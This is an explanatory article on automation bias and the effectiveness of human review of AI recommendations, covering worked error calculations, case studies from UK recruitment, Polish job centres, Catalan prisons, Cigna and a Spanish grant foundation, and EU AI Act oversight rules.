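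Finally, a system's record may affect how closely people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for organisations whose models are improving, because reviewers have less reason to look for mistakes as they find fewer of them. But Beck and colleagues found that people who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more suspicious of the next seven than people who saw three correct ones. A few early mistakes may not be enough to change how someone reviews, although the 2015 study of algorithm aversion might suggest otherwise.

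### What is an imperfect reviewer worth?

A reviewer removes some errors and adds others, so the value of review depends on both:

errors after review = wrong recommendations × (1 − share caught) + correct recommendations × share wrongly overturned

Suppose a benefits office receives 200 AI recommendations to grant or refuse claims, and 10% of them are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore corrects 6 of the 20 errors, leaving 14, and adds about 4 new errors by overturning correct recommendations. The office makes about 18 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if it had accepted every recommendation.

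The table changes only the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

| Errors caught | Errors that survive | New errors | Total | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 1.6 more |
| 30% | 14 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 2.4 fewer |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 | 6.4 fewer |
| 80% | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 fewer |
| 100% | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 fewer |

A reviewer who catches fewer than 18% of the errors makes the decisions worse. The reviewer who catches 30% improves them slightly, but if reviewing all 200 files takes 40 hours, that reviewer spends about 17 hours for each error avoided. A reviewer who catches 80% spends just over three hours for each.

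Both 30% and 80% are realistic for some kinds of error, since they are close to what Beck and colleagues found for broken rules and typing mistakes. Overturning only 2% of correct recommendations may be optimistic. When the Los Angeles caseworkers saw a correct suggestion on the harder questions, 27% of their answers were still wrong. A reviewer who overturned correct recommendations at that rate would add about 49 errors, far more than the 20 to catch. Choosing between granting and refusing is simpler than answering a question with four or five possible answers, so the real rate should be lower than 27%, but it could easily be above 2%.

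On these numbers, human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If only 2% of 200 recommendations are wrong, the AI has made 4 errors. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of the 196 correct recommendations adds about 4 more, and so has to correct nearly all of the AI's errors to break even.

An office cannot tell from the override rate how accurate its reviewer is. The reviewer who catches 30% of errors overturns about 10 of the 200 recommendations, or 5%. Someone who overturned 10 at random would have the same override rate but would on average correct one error and create nine, leaving 28 wrong decisions instead of 18.

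The totals also give every error the same weight, though errors are rarely equally bad. If the 6 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 4 new ones are payments to people who narrowly fail to qualify, the review did more good than a net gain of two suggests. If the reviewer instead stopped 6 undeserved payments and wrongly refused 4 people their rent, the review may have done harm overall.

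### Do explanations help?

Showing reviewers why the AI recommended something does not always help them reject recommendations made for bad reasons. In its summary of the research, *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, without improving the joint performance of person and machine.

Suppose that a reviewer at the benefits office, working without explanations, catches 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct recommendations. The office then makes 32 wrong decisions (14 missed errors and 18 wrongly overturned recommendations). With explanations, the reviewer trusts the AI more, catches only 20% of the errors and wrongly overturns 4% of the correct recommendations, so the total falls to about 23 (16 + 7). A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that explanations had made the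 reviewer better at the job, even though the reviewer now misses more of the AI's mistakes and the office would still do slightly better with no reviewer.

Language models make the problem worse because they can explain any answer fluently, even a wrong one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip their own checks. A model that has misread an eligibility rule can still give a clear explanation based on the misreading. A tired caseworker may find the explanation convincing, though it doesn't show whether the claimant qualifies.

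Explanations do not always increase trust. Gaudeul's professionals could see how the model had graded each of an applicant's characteristics, but they still mostly ignored it. Explanations can also be useful when a task is difficult, according to an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Wilson and colleagues cite. This makes sense if checking the explanation is much quicker than solving the problem from scratch, as it would be when calculating someone's income but not when judging whether they are telling the truth.

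Sources seem more useful than explanations. *Is That Clear?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject the incorrect ones. It also cites evidence that people rely less on an answer that includes a first-person expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". This helps only if such phrases appear mainly in incorrect answers, because adding them to correct answers would lead people to reject more of those too.

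Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers word-for-word quotations from the benefit rules so that they can confirm an answer themselves. They warn that this depends on caseworkers having the time and motivation to read the quotations. In their experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed a question that checked whether they had read the instructions closely.

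## What do reviewers do in real organisations?

Employers and job centres rarely know which recommendations are wrong, so researchers usually measure what reviewers do, such as which files they open, how long they spend on each one and how often they change the result. Many reviewers accept nearly everything the system proposes, but these measures alone can't show whether they are wrong to do so.

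### The UK recruitment study

The UK regulator, the ICO, published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of automated hiring tools, on 31 March 2026. The study draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

The ICO contacted 37 employers, according to the *Introduction* to its study. It identified possible employers through web searches and the websites of companies that sell recruitment tools, then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. Most of the 37 believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

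The ICO chose employers that seemed likely to automate decisions, so the share among all UK employers could be much lower than 16 in 37. But some of the other 21 may have had the same problem without the ICO seeing clear evidence of it. The study was not an audit, and the evidence came from the employers, who had good reason to describe their reviews as careful.

The disagreement was mostly about suitability scores. Employers said they required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then select candidates by hand. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates.

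One of its case studies closely resembles the recruiter with 200 applications. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped them. A check of only the training materials and the manager's access to the files would not have revealed this.

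Managers have good reason to read a green application carefully, because they may soon spend an hour interviewing the person, but they can reject a red one with a click. They also rarely find out that someone they rejected was good, so after a year they may believe that the tool is reliable about red candidates even though they have never tested this.

The ICO found in earlier research that many suppliers did not design or market their tools to make decisions. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

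The law firm DLA Piper calls properly reviewing every candidate "a high bar" and expects many employers with large volumes of applications to provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The second profile contained about two-thirds of people and received most of the resources. The third contained around 30%, including people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions, and job centres offered people in this profile little in practice.

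A clerk could accept or change the profile. AlgorithmWatch's April 2019 article *Poland* reports early statistics suggesting that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles. Joanna Mazur and co-authors, who studied the ministry's internal documents, give a later figure of below 4%.

AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the profiles in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Agreeing with the computer was also easier, because clerks had to justify their choice only when they disagreed.

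Many clerks seem to have accepted profiles from a system they thought poor. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Their acceptance looks more like rubber-stamping than automation bias, so warning the clerks not to trust computers would probably have changed little.

The override rate also missed some of the clerks' disagreement with the system. Clerks entered most of the information during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers, and Mazur and co-authors note that some chose answers to influence the result. Because they did this before the computer calculated the profile, it didn't count as an override. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes some clerks who adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person and others who used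 it as one part of a broader assessment, though many left the decision to the computer.

It was also hard for a clerk to prove that a profile was wrong. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, later changing the target to 70% and 15%, and had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. A clerk might think someone in the third profile needed training, but there was no fact about that person that the score had got wrong.

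Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which personal data the system could use. The government then abolished it.

### Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions about temporary leave and parole. Staff interview each prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter their findings. A fixed statistical formula calculates the risk, and about 100 staff called validators then decide whether the rating is right.

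Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that the algorithm's result matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. By that estimate, validators disagreed with the algorithm in at most about one in 20 cases. He gave the figure in an interview, and it is not a published count.

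Researchers can check RisCanvi's predictions against records of who later returned to prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) did this for 1,881 releases in 2019. In about 29% of cases the person reoffended and returned to prison within five years, and RisCanvi had failed to predict 84% of these. Its predictions were right in 71.5% of all cases, compared with about 71% if it had predicted that nobody would reoffend.

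RisCanvi therefore missed roughly 460 reoffenders in this group. If validators changed 5% of the ratings, they changed about 94. Even if every change had corrected a missed reoffender, they would have caught only about a fifth of the 460. The comparison is rough because Camps was not talking about these cases, but it shows that validators can agree with nearly all the ratings even when the rate of one kind of error is very high.

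This does not show that the validators were careless. Reoffending is hard to predict, and the method that Singh and Castillo recommend missed 31% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 28% of non-reoffenders. They also cite research finding that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk. If validators had overruled RisCanvi more often, they might have kept more people in prison unnecessarily.

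Evidence from the US also suggests that more overrides do not necessarily help. Federal officers who supervise people after prison can override a risk tool's rating. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that these overrides did not improve prediction.

Several people can also handle a Catalan prisoner's RisCanvi rating without any of them examining it closely. The judge who considers parole receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges regard the decision as the prison administration's, which makes the rating very difficult to appeal. Yet a 2024 audit found that frontline staff were confused about how the system finally determines risk, Euronews (2024) reported. The judge and the prison staff may each assume that the other checks the rating.

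### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 AI recommendations, and reviewers in each office change 20 of them, or 2%. In the first office, the AI made 20 mistakes and the reviewers corrected them all. In the second, it made 200 mistakes and the reviewers corrected 20. The offices report the same override rate, but the second has made 180 wrong decisions.

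To tell the two apart, someone has to know how many recommendations were wrong. Catalonia can find out years later by checking who returned to prison. An employer can't do the same for rejected applicants, since it never sees how well they would have done the job. It can't rely on a trend in the override rate either, because a fall from 10% to 2% could mean that the supplier improved the tool or that the reviewers stopped reading.

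The time reviewers spend on each case is sometimes better evidence. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the US health insurer Cigna identified claims for tests or treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

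At that speed, one doctor could reject all 300,000 in about 100 hours. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this figure rules out careful review, which an override rate cannot do. It doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong, since a simple rule about which tests suit which diagnosis may often be right. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine claims. It also said no patient was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment, though a rejected claim could still leave a patient with the bill.

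A longer review time is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has a file open for ten minutes may have read it closely or may have been doing something else.

The Polish, Catalan and Cigna systems used conventional software. Comparable figures for generative AI are scarce. The Home Office, for example, measured the quality of its asylum summaries but not what caseworkers did with them.

### A foundation that checks every proposed rejection

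The manager in the ICO's case study read the applications that the tool rated highly. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, asks its reviewers to read the ones that its AI marks for rejection. Like many employers, the foundation receives far more applications than it accepts. Research teams send it 500 to 700 proposals for biomedical grants a year, and it funds about one in 20.

*AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, by Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, describes the screening process, in which three language models each sort every new proposal into one of three classes. The models were trained on past proposals and the scores experts gave them, and they do not generate text. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on the foundation's earlier selection committees look at it. If either has a reasonable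 doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes on to full expert review with the others.

In the first live round, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals for rejection. The reviewers confirmed 63 of these rejections and overturned 35 (36%). Only one of the 35 proposals reached the final interviews, and it did not win a grant.

The override rate of 36% is far higher than in Poland or Catalonia, mainly because the foundation wants reviewers to rescue a proposal whenever they are unsure. Sending a weak proposal to the experts wastes a few hours, whereas rejecting a good one could lose a valuable project. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. None of the rescued proposals won funding, so the models may have been right about nearly all of them.

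Nobody knows whether the 63 rejected proposals included a winner, because no expert reviewed them in full. A trial in the previous round gives a better idea. The foundation ran the models in the background while every proposal went through the normal selection process, and then compared the results:

| | Trial | First live round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
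| Rescued by reviewers | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86 (hypothetically) | 63 |
| Rescued proposals that won funding | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged proposals that reviewers rejected but that won funding | 1 | Unknown |

If about 5% of proposals win funding, 86 chosen at random would have included about four winners. The screening did much better, but it would have denied one team its grant.

In the trial, the reviewers also saw 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged. They knew the pile contained a few of these, but not which ones, and they rejected one that later won funding. Both winners they rejected were very different from the projects that usually succeed. Unusual proposals are hard to judge, both for a model that has learned from past scores and for a person reading quickly.

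The reviewers objected that they could not judge a proposal neutrally when they knew an algorithm had already rejected it. They discussed not being told which proposals the models had flagged. The foundation answered that the reviewers would then have to review every proposal in full, which it wanted to avoid.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues work for the foundation and its suppliers, but they call the human check superficial and say that reviewers have an incentive to agree with the models. Their main concern is that rejected applicants cannot appeal.

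Mistakes could also accumulate. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year, using the proposals that reviewers reject as examples of poor ones. If reviewers wrongly confirm the rejection of an unusual proposal, the next version of the models may be more likely to reject others like it.

An employer could copy this arrangement most easily if its tool proposed few rejections. The foundation's models flag about a fifth of proposals, so two people can look at every flagged proposal. The recruiter's tool marks 160 of 200 applications amber or red. If two people each checked all 160, they would together spend more time than the recruiter used to spend reading all 200, unless they read much faster.

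### Why reviewers go along with the system

Reviewers' workload often increases after an organisation introduces AI. The ICO points out that automated recruitment tools are "explicitly designed to reduce human labour". If a tool halves the time each case takes, a manager may give each caseworker twice as many cases. Caseworkers then no longer have time to work through a file as they did before the tool, even when a recommendation looks wrong.

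Targets can have a similar effect without anyone telling staff to agree with the computer. Suppose a job centre clerk has to see 20 people a day for 20 minutes each, and justifying a change to a profile takes 10 minutes. A clerk who disagrees with one profile in ten will spend 20 minutes a day on justifications and miss the target by one person, while a colleague who accepts every profile will meet it. The Polish ministry also wanted clerks to keep the final say and decisions to become more uniform, but every profile a clerk changed made decisions less uniform.

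Some decisions also expose reviewers to more blame than others. A clerk who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system, but one who wrongly rejects a recommendation has to defend a personal judgement. In a prison, it probably also matters whether a validator raises or lowers a prisoner's rating. If the validator lowers it and the prisoner then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report the decision. If the validator raises it and the prisoner stays in prison, nobody can show that this was a mistake.

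Almost 350 Polish job centres used the same scoring system, but AlgorithmWatch reports that staff used it very differently depending on the local organisational culture. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of caseworkers at these centres, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which people work. It finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all affect how well staff can oversee a system. An experiment with online volunteers leaves out most of these influences, so it may underestimate how often employees accept a recommendation they privately doubt.

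Reviewers may also lose the skill their review depends on. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. A recruiter who reads only green applications for two years gets little practice at spotting good candidates the tool has missed. A recruiter who joins after the tool is introduced may never have had that practice. The foundation's reviewers learned to judge proposals on committees that received the whole range. If the models remove more of the weak and unusual proposals each year, future reviewers will see fewer of them.

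None of these organisations has published measurements of this loss. The loss would be easy to miss, because a reviewer who can no longer recognise errors will change few recommendations, and a manager may take that as a sign that the tool is working well.

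## How can human review be made to work, and how can it be checked?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for human oversight of high-risk AI, and it mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). From December 2027, Article 14 will cover systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide benefit and asylum claims.

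Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the output, or to override or reverse it
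- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

"Support" could reasonably include enough time to read, but the act does not say so. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer should catch. Technical standards should eventually add detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement of the high-risk rules gives the EU's standards committee time to publish those standards.

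### Can anyone enforce a duty of awareness?

Article 14 requires a provider to *enable* awareness that users may rely too much on its system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if the provider never checks whether its warning works. Read literally, one sentence in the manual, such as "Users may rely too much on this system," would satisfy the requirement even if nobody remembered it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the article also requires oversight to be effective.

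Courts regularly decide what people knew or intended, so judging awareness is less of a problem than finding evidence of it. If reviewers keep deferring to a system, that could suggest nobody made them properly aware of the risk. But one wrongly approved rejection does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Showing a pattern requires many decisions or an experiment, and re-enacting an employer's review process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers learned about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention.

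Even an expert may not know which decision was right. Suppose a hiring tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, and its provider considers a selection fair only if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. But a reviewer who approves it has not necessarily deferred to the tool, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

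The explicit duty also falls only on the provider, although the employer can help prevent the bias too. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls the reviewers' training and workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the employer's duty to choose competent overseers should include making them aware of automation bias. This seems right, since it would make little sense to fine a provider because an employer gave its caseworkers too many files to read. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about fines might design a system that makes reviewers too doubtful, so that they reject good recommendations as well.

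An organisation that complied with both articles could still break the GDPR. After the SCHUFA ruling, a decision may count as automated if it draws strongly on a score, even when the person who makes it understands automation bias.

Auditors face a similar choice between evidence that is easy to collect and evidence that is reliable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with practical tests. On a checklist, an employer can tick "The overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much" after showing its staff one slide. A practical test measures whether overseers detect and correct faulty outputs, but it requires people who can design experiments, and the result may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the model. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing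 where the answers are unclear. They also point out that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

### Judging the case first

The experiments most directly suggest having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university department's account of an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, describes a test of an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care doctors. Those who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, even the doctors, whose accuracy otherwise held up well when the AI was wrong.

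*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with simulated medical emergencies, gives some idea of the benefit and drawback of delaying an AI's recommendation. In some cases, clinicians worked against a countdown and the recommendation appeared only after a delay. When a wrong recommendation appeared, 29 correct answers came from clinicians who had already chosen and did not change their minds, and only 6 from clinicians who first chose afterwards. But those who chose early may simply have been surer of their answers. The delay also meant that some good advice went unused, because in 103 of 306 cases with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared.

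The main drawback of this rule in casework is the time it takes. If the recruiter has to judge all 200 applications before seeing any colours, the work takes a full week again, and the tool provides a second opinion instead of saving labour. The extra time may be justified for asylum claims. An organisation with a large number of cases could apply the rule to a random sample or to the decisions that do most harm when they are wrong.

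Reviewers can also evade the rule by entering "reject" for every case and then changing their answer after seeing the AI's. Asking for a one-line reason with the first judgement makes this harder, and an auditor can check whether a reviewer's first judgements ever vary.

### Prompts that make people think

A less expensive approach is to interrupt reviewers just before they click "approve". Researchers call these interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The prompts that worked best were often the most frustrating to users, so a manager who chooses software by staff satisfaction may remove them.

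Slower designs do not always produce better decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), one group received recommendations and another used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which is meant to help people weigh possible answers for themselves. The second group took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 for the first, but was no more accurate overall.

The slower, hypothesis-driven design had one advantage, which was that it did not significantly change how much evidence people needed before giving a positive answer. People who received recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI. In a benefits office, a fraud tool that had the same effect as the recommendations could lead staff to accuse more claimants, both guilty and innocent, without changing overall accuracy, so a manager who monitored only accuracy would not notice.

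Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw two prompts. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light for each case, which showed the recommendation's average accuracy rating from three other language models. Doctors who saw these prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the margin of error was wide (1.4 to 13.9 points).

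The traffic light directs reviewers' attention to doubtful cases without slowing down the rest, which makes it attractive to a busy office. But it is another AI output, and reviewers may come to trust a green light as they once trusted the recommendation. It also depends on what material the other models are given. If all three are given only the summary of Samira's asylum interview and not the transcript, they cannot detect that the summary omits the police visit to her mother.

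### Reading the file and reviewing every rejection

Reviewers can find an omission only by checking the source file, so a rule that they must read it protects people in Samira's position better than any warning. Getting reviewers to follow that rule is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, so page references and a searchable transcript should help. An office could also set its software to open the transcript first and show the summary afterwards. This change is easy to make, but it loses most of the time the summary was meant to save.

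A narrower rule is to review every recommended rejection, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, and check favourable outcomes less closely. If there are too many rejections, reviewers rush.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with expertise in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the model's known weaknesses and concentrating on borderline cases. Both are sensible ways to use limited time, but a recruiter who concentrated on the borderline, amber applications would still miss Leila's, which the tool had confidently marked red.

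### Caseloads and the quality of the work

Reviewers often rubber-stamp decisions because they have too many cases, and smaller caseloads address that cause. The evidence for smaller caseloads is mostly indirect. Heavy workloads tend to make automation bias worse, but we can't infer from this how many more errors a caseworker would catch with half as many files. The cost is easier to calculate, because halving the caseload doubles the staff cost of each decision.

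More time also does little to help a reviewer who has stopped caring about the task. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the load mostly tolerable, but disliked the repetition and not knowing whether their comments changed anything. New features that let them choose which conversations to review and share examples helped somewhat, but the tutors remained unsure whether their comments had any influence.

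An employer could remove some of that doubt by telling the recruiter what happened to the applicants they moved out of the red pile. If several turned out to be good, the recruiter would have a reason to keep reading red files. Eight tutors are too few to show how much this would help, and their task had much lower stakes than a decision about someone's job.

### Training

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to document, and awareness is the only one that Article 14 mentions. But training does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all received AI training. Those who received some wrong recommendations from a language model scored 14 points lower than those who received error-free recommendations. The trial had no untrained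 group, so training may have reduced the drop.

Experience in the job helps more, but also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Experience can also make people dismiss good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and warns that they may underuse accurate recommendations.

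Practice at catching planted errors seems more promising than a lecture about bias. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations in which the AI's output is sometimes deliberately made wrong. A benefits office could do the same with closed cases, then show caseworkers which errors they missed. This would teach them how their particular tool fails, which general training cannot do.

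### A second reviewer

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The act does not require a second reviewer for hiring, credit or benefits.

A second reviewer can double the review work while preventing few additional wrong decisions. In the earlier benefits office example, 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, which leaves about 18 wrong decisions. If the office adds an equally good reviewer who works independently, and either reviewer can overturn a recommendation, together they catch 51% of the errors. About 10 errors remain, but the reviewers also create about 7 new ones, for a total of about 17.

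If both reviewers have to agree before they can overturn anything, they catch only 9% of the errors, and the total number of errors stays at about 18. It is better to send the cases they disagree on to someone with time to examine them properly. If that person always got them right, only the 10 errors that both reviewers had missed would remain.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. Two people who read the same incomplete summary will probably miss the same fact. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may simply agree with it.

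### Authority to override

A reviewer may recognise an error and still approve it, as some Polish job centre clerks probably did when they had to give a written reason only for disagreeing. Agreeing with the tool should require as much effort as disagreeing. If the recruiter must cite the application to interview someone whom the tool marked red, they should also have to cite it to reject that person. The organisation should also not count an honest override against a reviewer's targets, even if the override later proves wrong.

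Judges have unusually strong authority to disagree with software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on algorithmic risk scores. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, providing the scores made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. Judicial independence may be part of the explanation, but the review does not establish this. Judges also differ from benefits clerks in training, status and workload.

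### Gates and switches

All these remedies assume that a reviewer considers cases before the decisions take effect. Some overseers instead watch a system that already works without them and step in when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the two roles differ in kind.

A person's involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without them. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. Involvement is *corrective* if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent or change it, like someone with a hand on a switch. Suppose a model drafts a letter refusing a benefit. The official's involvement is constitutive if the letter waits for their approval, and corrective if it goes out after 24 hours unless they stop it. The difference matters most when the official is away or too busy, because the claimant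 then waits in the first case but is refused in the second.

A person who must click "approve" on every case is a gate, even if they never read anything. According to Baum and Laux, this person is formally in the loop but does not provide oversight, which requires someone prepared to notice problems and able to intervene. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring an effective switch, and suggest that a good switch may protect people better than a token gate that could satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR.

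The reading fits Article 14's references to monitoring and stopping a system. It fits less well with the passage on automation bias, which refers in particular to systems that provide "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". There the person makes the decision, so the act seems to make the same person both decision-maker and overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles, but consider it risky, because someone who depends on a tool to get through the day's cases is badly placed to judge how well it works. They recommend adding more independent oversight, such as a colleague who examines patterns across many decisions.

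That colleague cannot replace the first reviewer. Someone who finds a fault in the weekly log can improve next week's decisions, but last week's applicants have already received their rejections. A manager's switch also does not count as meaningful human involvement in a case under UK or EU rules if nobody looked at that case. An organisation that wants to say people make its decisions needs effective gates and someone outside the process to check them.

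### Time and override rates

The easiest check is to measure how long a reviewer spends on each case. A very short time can rule out careful review, as at Cigna, but a long time is much weaker evidence that the review was careful. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that in an image-recognition experiment, each additional ten seconds participants spent on their first answer was associated with a 2.2-point fall in accuracy. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave files open on purpose. A log of which pages they opened is harder to fake, though they can still scroll to the end without reading.

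Override rates are more informative when the organisation separates them by outcome and by group. An overall rate of 5% may hide that reviewers change 9% of recommendations to grant a benefit but only 1% of recommendations to refuse it. If reviewers override recommendations to reject men more often than recommendations to reject equally qualified women, the review may be discriminatory. But the AI may also make more mistakes about one group, in which case equal override rates would leave more of that group's errors uncorrected. Rates for small groups are unstable, since in a group of ten each override changes the rate by ten percentage points.

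A target for override rates would be a mistake because reviewers could meet it by changing recommendations in cases where little depends on the outcome. Even watching reviewers may prompt needless overrides. In the same image-recognition experiment, participants with reason to worry about how their use of AI looked to others followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, but replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. A manager who saw only the override rate might have thought these participants were more careful.

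### An audit with 50 planted errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Suppose a benefits office adds 50 altered cases to its reviewers' normal queue over three months. Each is a copy of a closed case, with the names changed and one error inserted into the AI's output. The reviewers know that the office does this but not which cases it has altered, and they catch 18 of the 50.

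| Planted error | Cases | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented fact | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| The wrong eligibility rule | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| A missing fact | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All | 50 | 18 | 36% |

The catch rate is 18/50, or 36%. The usual formula for its margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.13

The true rate is therefore probably between 23% and 49%. If the office trained its reviewers and they caught 25 of the next 50, the measured rate would rise to 50%, but the margin on the 14-point difference would be about 19 points, so the improvement could be luck. The office would need about 350 planted errors to reduce the margin on a single rate to 5 points. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one careless reviewer handled 30 of the 50, the result would reflect that person's work more than the office's as a whole.

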